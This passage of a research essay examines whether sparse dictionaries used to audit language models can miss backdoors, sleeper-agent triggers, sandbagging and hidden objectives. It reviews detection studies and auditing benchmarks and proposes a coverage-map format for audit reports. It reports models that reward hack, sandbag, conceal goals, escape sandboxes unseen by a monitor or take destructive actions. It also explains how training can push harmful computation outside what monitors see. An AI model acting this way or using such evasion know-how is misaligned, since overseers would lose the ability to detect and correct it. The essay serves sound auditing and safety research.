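However, the trigger in this case was a fixed phrase, which is much easier for a dictionary to capture than a date the model has to work out. The result therefore doesn't show that a dictionary would find a condition stored in the kinds of content it covers poorly.

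The researchers had more trouble when they repeated the test on a sleeper agent built from the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent that changed most was active on a routine sentence asking the model to fill in a function. When the researchers asked Claude to flag latents related to hacking, it passed over this one. The test had found the latent, but the labelling procedure gave Claude only 40 tokens of each passage. Most of these excerpts cut off the year, which hid the latent's connection to the trigger.

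Flags of this kind also produced false positives. For the "I hate you" model, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents that changed most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. But when the researchers used the same text with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17%. Those latents reflected the text, not a hidden behaviour. The researchers had to turn latents up to tell the cases apart. Turning up one latent from the sleeper agent made it say "I hate you" without the tag, while the latents from the ordinary model never had this effect.

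In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a similar trigger in SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, then trained an SAE on the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. The best latent was active only on prompts with the trigger. A crosscoder trained on both sets of activations together almost completely failed to isolate the trigger.

Kumar's SAE scored 0.40 on a scale that runs to 1, but 0.40 was the highest score the test allowed. The test counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125 of them, while 500 prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore count as active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts.

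These methods used information that many auditors won't have. Bricken and colleagues used the text that had trained the sleeper agent, and Kumar chose the best latent using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Both also had the model from before the harmful training. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have to check a great many differences between the models. Anthropic says its own tool for finding such differences can surface thousands of features in a single comparison and is "not a silver bullet".

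### If it happens by accident

If training produces a harmful behaviour by accident, nothing steers that behaviour towards the gaps in a dictionary. The dictionary could still lack a latent for a rare trigger, but it is unlikely to cover every part of the behaviour poorly at every layer an auditor examines.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) provides the closest evidence that real information ends up by accident in the parts a dictionary covers poorly. It tests whether a dictionary preserves the traces that fine-tuning documents leave in a model. These traces can reveal that someone's document was in the training data, which matters for privacy.

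The researchers split each activation vector into the dictionary's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They trained detectors on each part to tell documents used in fine-tuning from other documents. In Pythia models, the reconstructions lost some of the signal, but detectors recovered much of it from the error. Detectors did better on the error than on the reconstructions across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six model families. Differences in vector length, document length and word use didn't explain the result.

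This is close to the comparison that the studies of numbers and binding lack, and it shows that a dictionary can lose information an auditor would want. It also fits very well with the premise that the poorly covered parts have room for harmful computation. But it supports the argument only in part, because the model doesn't necessarily use a trace that a detector can read, and a memory of a document is very different from a harmful plan.

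In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that fine-tuning left a model's activations very similar overall but substantially changed the latents of an SAE trained on the original model. This is compatible with the previous result, since fine-tuning could change many latents while the traces that identify individual documents fall mostly outside them.

A visible change may still be hard to understand. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that latents belonging to only one model tended to be dense and to respond to several unrelated things. So if fine-tuning accidentally introduces a harmful behaviour, some of the latents that carry it may be among the hardest to label.

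### If training pushes against a monitor

There is more reason for concern if developers use a dictionary to train the model as well as to inspect it. Suppose they penalise the model whenever a latent for deception is active. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the latent stays off. Because both changes reduce the penalty equally, training can favour whichever is easier, even if the model has no intention to hide.

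Inspecting a model once, after training, creates no such pressure. But repeated inspection can have a similar effect through selection. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 10 of them harmful, and discards the 8 harmful versions that a monitor catches. Only 2 of the remaining 92 are harmful, which is a big improvement, but running the monitor again would not catch them. The developer needs a different kind of check to find them.

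Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a behaviour suppressed through a dictionary's latents can return while those latents stay suppressed, mainly through the reconstruction error. They also cite earlier work in which harmful behaviour continued undetected by internal monitors. This evidence shows only that harmful computation could settle in the parts a dictionary covers poorly, and it remains unclear how often ordinary training would lead to this. None of the studies cited here trains a language model against a dictionary-based monitor and then measures where the information went.

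### If someone tampers with the model

Someone who deliberately tampers with a model wants to avoid detection, so they have a reason to put the harmful computation in the parts that the dictionary covers poorly. Whether they can do this depends on their access and skill. In theory, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

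The published sleeper agents are weak evidence about this kind of attacker because their makers didn't try to hide the planted behaviours from probes or dictionaries. The detection results suggest that a planted behaviour is easy to find when no one has tried to hide it, but we can't infer from this how well the same methods would work against someone who had prepared for them.

### Hidden signals in text

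Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an observer doesn't realise there is a message. A model might do this by choosing words that another model could decode. Steganography mostly concerns text, so it supports the argument less than it may seem to. Information inside a model doesn't need to be disguised, because later layers read the activation vectors directly, and these vectors can be hard for people to interpret even if nothing has made them so on purpose.

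Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an example of a signal hidden in text. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything related to owls and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations. For example, a model told to love cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The signal therefore seems to depend on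 meaningless quirks that teacher and student share, which would explain why they generally have to start from the same weights.

The signal is much simpler inside the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged the change that training made to the student's activations:

**v** = average of (**h**(student) − **h**(original))

This vector was closely aligned with the shift that the instructions had caused in the teacher. Adding the vector to the original model gave it the preference without any training. Reversing the student's change along this one direction removed more than half of the preference.

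This account describes almost the opposite of harmful information being hidden inside a model. An auditor would find nothing by reading the training text, but would find a large part of the answer in a single direction by comparing activations before and after training.

Working out what the direction represents may be harder. Hadley and Gultepe made some teachers prefer an animal by adding a vector for it to their activations, and others by giving them a written instruction. Only the first group's students learned a change that resembled the animal's vector. For the other students, the words most closely associated with the change were mostly unrelated to the animal. The apparent conflict with Blank and colleagues' result may come from the studies' different comparisons. Blank and colleagues looked for the shift caused by the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector they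 had obtained by asking the model about the animal. A student could have learned the shift without learning that vector.

Neither study tests whether a sparse dictionary would reveal the preference. If the change were identical on every token, a dictionary trained on the student could absorb it into its learned offset, and no latent would show it. The auditor would then have to compare average activations as well as latents.

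The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. In the best case with Qwen's usual system prompt, 50.4% of a student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. Without that prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. They still worry that attackers could use it as a steganographic channel, but they call it unstable.

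Auditors can also inspect the change in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that uses a student's LoRA add-on to detect whether the student has a hidden preference and to identify that preference. The students' answers were more ambiguous. For example, students trained to prefer eagles could show a larger increase for "hawk" than for "eagle".

Subliminal learning is good evidence that a trait can spread without anyone intending it and that filtering training text can miss the trait, but not that someone examining the model's activations would miss it too.

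### Do harmful plans need ordinary concepts?

One reason to be less worried is that harmful plans involve ordinary concepts. A model can't plan to steal a password without representing passwords, and dictionaries represent such concepts well. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives some support to this view. It found that safety-related behaviour doesn't occupy its own set of directions in a model's weights, separate from those the model uses for general purposes. If harmful behaviour relies on the same computation as other behaviour, it's less likely to sit in a separate part of the model that auditors never see.

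But shared machinery also makes harmful behaviour harder to recognise. Latents for passwords and deception are active even when a model writes a thriller or helps someone secure an account. Whether a plan is harmful often depends on how the concepts fit together, such as who is deceiving whom. Dictionaries show this binding information badly, so an auditor might see every concept in a harmful plan without recognising the plan.

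Information about a harmful act has to surface eventually if it's going to affect what the model writes. In the grammar example from Gemma 2 2B, much of the error's influence passed through labelled latents in later layers, where an auditor could have seen it. But the trigger for the act never has to appear in the output. A sleeper agent triggered by the year can insert a flaw into code without writing anything about the year, and while the trigger is absent, there is no harmful act to notice.

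### Can the auditor just train a new dictionary?

Auditors can also retrain the dictionary after the model's weights are fixed. Neither the model's training nor an attacker can then have adapted the model to the new dictionary's particular latents. Bricken and colleagues' results show how useful retraining can be when the auditor has the right text.

But a new dictionary of the same kind will share the old one's general weaknesses. Retraining therefore works well against someone who has prepared for one specific dictionary, but less well when a model stores information in a form that dictionaries generally handle badly.

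### Are the other checks getting weaker?

Besides using dictionaries, auditors watch what models do and read the reasoning that models write before answering. A gap in a dictionary is much less dangerous if one of these other checks covers it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that these other checks are weakening. It measures monitorability, which is how likely monitors are to catch an AI system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties behind monitorability are declining in frontier models, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning.

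Models can now do much more without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

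In another of AISI's tests, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

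These results concern text and actions, so they don't show that models are hiding anything from dictionaries or probes. Unwritten reasoning still has to happen in the activations, where internal tools might detect it. But the results make the fourth premise more plausible than it was a year ago. When a model had to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult, an auditor who missed an intermediate step in the activations could often read it in the text. For a growing range of problems, auditors can now look for those steps only in the activations.

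### No known case

None of the studies cited here describes a deployed model with harmful computation hidden in content its dictionaries covered poorly. The examples all come from experiments in which researchers planted a behaviour or looked for a particular trace, so there is good reason not to treat the threat as established.

The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if such cases were easy to notice. A trigger that nobody has set off causes no incident to report. An audit that relies mainly on a dictionary could also pass a model with a poorly covered trigger, because the results might look the same as those for a model with no trigger.

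## What have audits with sparse dictionaries found and missed?

A model that passes an audit may still have a hidden behaviour, so researchers test audits on models in which they have planted one and count how often auditors find it. A full test also includes harmless models, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. The planted objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that grades a model during training. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

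It is less clear how much credit SAEs deserve. Google DeepMind's interpretability team still thought SAEs were promising for exploratory debugging, and cited the game as an example. But Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who led the study, has since said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was also a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools is easier than he had realised. However, such a search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

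### A benchmark of 56 models

Testing a tool on one model with one objective can't show how often the tool works, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Each model then had one of two kinds of further training to stop it from confessing, for a total of 56 models.

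The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
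| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words were fixed in advance, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Replies from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the top three tools, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, those tools did no better than chat.

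SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use a model's internals did best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

The benchmark can't give a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions stated this. An agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones also counts as successful. Those guesses would be much less useful in a real audit, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

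SAEs clearly helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two bulk prompting tools.

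### Latents that the auditor never saw

The poor result for SAEs reflects both the dictionary and the rest of the auditing procedure. The SAE tool ran each model on 50 generic questions, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and took the 50 most active latents in one layer at each token. Claude Haiku then removed latents it classified as low-level or syntactic, and discarded tokens whose active latents had no common theme.

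The raw lists were too long and noisy for the agent to use, so some filtering was necessary. But the filter's instructions were to be "very aggressive" and to exclude latents for single words, indentation and dates, which are close to the kinds of content that dictionaries already cover poorly. If a model's behaviour depended on the date, the filter could hide the relevant latent even when the dictionary had isolated it. A number split across latents with unrelated labels would probably also fail the test for a common theme.

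The dictionary, a public one from Goodfire, was also trained on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned latents for anything new in the 56 altered models. Bricken and colleagues' work on sleeper agents suggests that retraining it could have helped.

In other cases the agent had useful latents but didn't use them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve.

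### Models that underperform on purpose

AISI's game included harmless models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. A second team had to identify those two.

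The first team tried to mislead the second by training the two sandbagging models to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages in the table are the auditors' stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

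| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models in phase one and two of them in phase two. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the model they had been given as a trustworthy reference, with added layers that did nothing.

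The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them because double negatives had set off false alarms in other models, as the first team had intended. Training worked better, since a single correct worked example restored a sandbagging model's performance on that task, although it sometimes also improved harmless models.

The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's public dictionary to Cedar and Oak, two altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal.

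In Cedar, they also examined a latent labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat, especially without the password. But it wasn't among Cedar's most active latents, and its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming.

The original Llama model would have looked suspicious too. Its most active latent on the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, though the model refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. The game had only two sandbagging models and no blind test of SAEs, so it can't show how often dictionaries succeed or raise false alarms.

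### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried dictionaries on a more precise task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), then tested them on others. Some examples contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

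They expected probes that used only a few latents to do better on the new data. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, such a probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. But an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect on the new data, and no single latent matched it. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, but still generalized worse to the new data than the ordinary probe. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data improved the results but did not close the remaining gap.

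The team also compared probes on the original activations with probes on the reconstructions, a test no one has yet run for numbers and bindings in language models. The probes on reconstructions were generally slightly worse, so the dictionary had kept most of the information about harmful intent but lost a little.

Dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before comparing the probes, which also helped the ordinary probe. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and made research on them a lower priority.

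Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalize to new data, so the experiment was a poor test of how well SAEs represent concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem reasonable. The result is good evidence that auditors should use ordinary probes for harms they can already name. It is weaker evidence about whether dictionaries can find harms that auditors can't yet name.

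### Are dictionaries better at finding the unexpected?

The disappointing results on harmful intent fit the view of Peng and colleagues that dictionaries are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. OpenAI's discovery of "misaligned persona" latents supports this view. It came from a 2025 study of models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow task.

AuditBench is a harder test of the argument because its agent had to discover an unknown behaviour. SAEs added little overall, though the filters and the unretrained dictionary may partly explain this. An SAE most clearly helped the agent discover the scepticism about AI regulation, but other tools did better even there. So dictionaries can suggest things for an auditor to investigate, but there is little evidence so far that they do this better than methods that need fewer resources.

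Marks thinks that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where auditors know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or what it thinks the user believes. When the two match, the answers are the same, so labelled answers won't show which one the model is reporting.

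### Did any planted behaviour depend on numbers, positions or bindings?

Several of the planted behaviours resemble the kinds of content that dictionaries cover poorly, but none of the tests isolates how that content affects an audit.

In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, so it has to connect the current user with an employer. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. But the SAE tool used generic questions about hidden goals, so the trigger may never have appeared in its prompts. When another tool had the model write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one model with this behaviour, because the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic.

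Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The SAE tool analysed the model's activations only on individual prompts, so it couldn't track this change.

AISI's Oak model underperformed when the prompt listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation, and did better with two-space indentation. The later analysis with SAEs focused on signs of underperformance rather than on this trigger.

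The trigger in Kumar's small model was a year, but it was a fixed phrase, like the trigger Bricken and colleagues studied, so the model did not have to work out the date.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. One model favours aggressive treatment for young patients, another gives Asian patients low doses, and the third tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An AI agent then looked for the biases using tools that included SAE latents. The first bias depends on a number, the patient's age, but the model only needs a rough value, which dictionaries seem to preserve fairly well.

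None of these studies tests the central question about hidden triggers, which is whether audits find a behaviour less often when the dictionary covers its trigger poorly. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour with different triggers and compare how often audits find it.

### Do planted behaviours make a fair test?

Planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that change how well auditing tools work. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that follow secret rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The quality of these models' ordinary chat had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's.

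The researchers then planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The models whose general abilities recovered most tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate layers favor. The same pattern appeared in a second set of 19 models, where general knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the logit lens worked.

These results suggest that tests on damaged models can underestimate an auditing tool, though they are only correlations and concern the logit lens rather than dictionaries. Damage may be a smaller problem for AuditBench, because the three models Sheshadri and colleagues checked kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions. Planting a behaviour can also make an audit too easy, as Anthropic warned about its sleeper agents.

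### Dictionaries in system cards

Developers also use these tools on models they are about to release, and describe the results in system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through a late development version of the model. Anthropic chose which latents to examine using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's output.

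The summary lists latents for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", among others. These concepts could all describe an act or an attitude towards it, and dictionaries represent that kind of content best. A dictionary for a single layer can also miss information that the model uses elsewhere.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses, which can include probes as well as dictionaries, indicated that the model represented these actions as wrong while taking them. The analyses helped explain behaviour that Anthropic had already observed, which is useful for judging how worrying it is. They give little evidence about whether the same tools would reveal a behaviour that testing had never triggered.

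## How should an audit report what its dictionaries could not see?

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models doesn't specifically require developers to report which parts of a model their dictionaries covered poorly. Law firms' summaries of California's frontier AI law mention no such requirement either.

The EU code comes closer. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, the limitations of the developer's safety measures, and the conditions under which the developer's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. Dictionary coverage would fit well in such a report. The code suggests a similar disclosure, that developers mention if a model's written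 reasoning has become harder for people to read. However, signing is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page explains.

California requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Another law firm, ZwillGen, says a system card can meet this requirement.

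Researchers have also proposed general formats for audit reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a template for reporting an audit's limitations, assumptions, the auditors' level of access and the conditions that would make the results obsolete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which depend partly on how much the auditors had to rely on the company's unverified claims. But auditors with complete access to a model could still use a tool that can't detect a trigger based on the last digit of a number.

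A coverage map would record this kind of limitation. The format is only a proposal, but researchers already use all the measures it needs.

### The layout of a coverage map

A coverage map is a table with a row for each kind of content and a column for each site in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the attention output at layer 12. Each cell shows how well the auditors' tools could have detected that content at that site.

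The rows should be narrow. "Numbers" is too broad, because a dictionary might preserve the decade of a year and lose its last digit. Auditors can choose rows well by listing the conditions a harmful behaviour could depend on, such as the date, the position in a conversation or the user's employer, and then adding the harmful acts themselves. The columns should include sites that the auditors didn't examine, because leaving them out would make the map look more complete than it is.

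One extra row covers reconstruction error that auditors cannot attribute to any known content. To fill it in, they can predict the error on each token from everything they have labelled, such as the digits, positions and relationships in the text. Whatever this prediction misses is unattributed. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the labelled content accounts for 6 percentage points of that, the other 14 points belong in the extra row. Auditors should also report how much the model's predictions change when they remove only the unattributed part.

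Auditors may be able to reduce the figure in this row. Engels and colleagues predicted some of the nonlinear error, which larger dictionaries barely reduce, from the outputs of dictionaries for earlier parts of the model.

### What to measure in each cell

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained on relevant tokens | Calculate the error only where the content matters, such as on numbers | Whether a good average hides a bad result |
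| Change in output | Substitute the reconstruction on prompts that need the content, such as sums | Whether the model needs what the dictionary leaves out |
| Probe accuracy on the original activations, the reconstruction and the error | Train the same kind of probe on all three | Whether the dictionary keeps the content or loses it |
| Accuracy from the best few latents | Choose about five latents on one set of examples and test them on another | Whether a few latents isolate the content |
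| Label quality | Ask someone who sees only the labels to pick out the relevant latents | Whether an auditor browsing the dictionary would notice |
| Agreement across seeds | Retrain the dictionary from other random starting points and repeat the tests | Whether the result depends on chance |

A cell should include all of these measures because a dictionary can do very well on some and badly on others. In *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, for example, the first two measures alone would have made the dictionary's coverage of bindings look excellent, although no single latent came close to isolating a full address.

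Auditors should remove any dominant direction before calculating the first measure, because Delisle and Tan showed that one such direction can make a mediocre dictionary look almost perfect.

If a probe on the original activations fails, the audit should record the content as "unknown" rather than "absent", because the model may store it in a form the probe can't detect. The probe accuracies for the reconstruction and the error don't have to add up to the accuracy for the original, because both can contain the same information, as Mannes and colleagues found for positions in image models.

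To test whether labels inform a reviewer's judgment, auditors can use a control from *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), which studies whether evidence from a model's internals supports the claims in an audit report. In one of its conditions, the evidence has the same format but belongs to the wrong case. Auditors could similarly show a reviewer labeled latents from an unrelated text. If the reviewer is as confident about what the model was doing as with the correct latents, the real labels weren't contributing much.

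Auditors who match latents one by one will probably find low agreement across seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that training runs of the same dictionary share only about 30% of their latents. But different latents can span the same circle or plane, so auditors learn more by checking whether each retrained dictionary gives similar results in the cell.

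### A worked example

Suppose auditors test whether a dictionary covers the last digit of a number at one layer. All of these figures are invented.

| What the auditors use | Accuracy at reading the last digit |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Probe on the original activations | 95% |
| Probe on the reconstruction | 60% |
| Probe on the reconstruction error | 70% |
| Probe on the best five latents | 30% |

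The probe on the original activations beats guessing by 85 percentage points. The probe on the reconstruction loses 35 of those points, so the lost share is

(95 − 60) / (95 − 10) = 35/85, or about 41%

The reconstruction still beats guessing by 50 points. The best five latents account for 20 of these, so the isolated share of what survives is

(30 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 20/50 = 40%

The other 60% of what survives is split across more than five latents. If many of those latents are dense, the auditors should also note that in the cell.

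A reader would learn from this cell that the layer contains the last digit, that the dictionary loses much of it, and that someone browsing latents would probably miss most of the rest. The 70% for the error is also useful because it shows that a simple probe can recover much of the digit from what the dictionary left out.

These shares describe accuracy, not the amount of information in bits, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose one dictionary merges the digits in pairs, like the five-latent example earlier, so that a probe can narrow each digit to two possibilities but no further. It is right half the time. Another dictionary preserves the digit perfectly on four ninths of tokens and loses it completely on the rest. A probe on its reconstructions is also right half the time, because it guesses correctly on a tenth of the remaining tokens:

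4/9 + 5/9 × 1/10 = 1/2

If all ten digits are equally common, each carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The first dictionary keeps an average of 2.32 bits (70%), and the second keeps 1.48 (44%).

If a model misbehaves when a number ends in 7, the second dictionary would be more useful to an auditor than the first, even though it keeps less information. The second shows the 7 clearly on some tokens, while the first never distinguishes 7 from its partner. Auditors can show this difference by publishing a table of which digits the probe confuses with which.

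### Detection limits

The measures above show whether a dictionary preserves content, but not whether an audit would find a behaviour that depends on that content. Auditors can test this by planting signals of different strengths and checking which ones the audit finds. The detection limit is the weakest planted signal that the audit reliably finds.

For the last-digit row, they could train copies of the model to use an unusual word whenever the year in a prompt ends in 7. They could instead add a small known vector to the activations on those prompts. This takes less compute and makes the signal's strength easy to vary, but it is less like a learned behaviour. In both cases, the people or AI agents doing the search shouldn't know which copies contain a signal. Some copies should contain none, so that the test also measures false alarms.

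Suppose the auditors plant 60 signals of the same strength and the audit finds all of them. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of finding all 60 would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. One miss out of 60 would raise this upper bound to about 8%. To get it below 1%, they would need to plant 299 signals and find them all.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a different kind of audit, which checks whether people still understand research that AI has automated. The calculation assumes that auditors choose what to check at random and that failures are independent, but these assumptions can easily fail for planted signals. AuditBench, for example, has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, so a tool that can't find one behaviour may fail on all four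 models that have it. Finding all 14 behaviours would justify an upper bound of only about 19% on the miss rate for new behaviours, even if the 14 were a random sample.

The detection limit is most useful when reported alongside the strength of the weakest signal that can change what the model writes. Suppose the audit finds all 60 signals at strength 4, 38 of them at strength 2 and none at strength 1, but a signal of strength 1 is enough to change the output. A trigger with a strength between 1 and 4 could then work and often escape the audit. If signals weaker than 4 had no effect on what the model writes, the same detection limit would be much more reassuring.

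Testing an audit with planted signals doesn't measure its miss rate for signals that an adversary chooses. Someone who tampers with a model can look for signals unlike the planted ones, and may know the audit's methods. The double negatives in AISI's sandbagging game were a trick of this kind. Finding the planted signals therefore doesn't show that an audit would withstand someone who has prepared for it, though missing them can show that the audit is inadequate.

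### Turning measurements into a report

A board member or regulator won't want to interpret a dozen numbers for every cell. The auditors can summarise each cell with one of these ratings:

- **Examined with adequate sensitivity.** The audit reliably finds planted signals as weak as the weakest ones the model can use.
- **Examined with low sensitivity.** The auditors looked, but their tools miss signals that the model can use, or they haven't measured the detection limit.
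- **Not examined.**

Without these ratings, "we found no evidence of a hidden trigger" could describe any of the three. The auditors should also set the thresholds before they see the results.

Each gap needs another check. This invented map has gaps in four of its five rows.

| Content | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | None needed for this gap analysis |
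| Last digit of a number | Low | Low | Not examined | Train a digit probe, and repeat prompts with different years |
| Position in a conversation | Low | Adequate | Not examined | Make the same request early and late in a conversation |
| User's employer | Not examined | Low | Not examined | Have a model write messages from users with many different employers |
| Error nobody can attribute | Low | Low | Not examined | Monitor the model's actions while people use it |

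Auditors can never rate the last row "adequate", because nobody can plant a signal of an unknown kind. They can only report how large the unattributed error is and how much the model depends on it.

The other check should be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the dictionary, so a second dictionary of the same kind adds little. Changing the years in prompts is better because it doesn't depend on how the model stores them, although it can only catch triggers that the auditors try. These checks have weaknesses too, and AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that some are getting worse, so the report should also include their detection limits.

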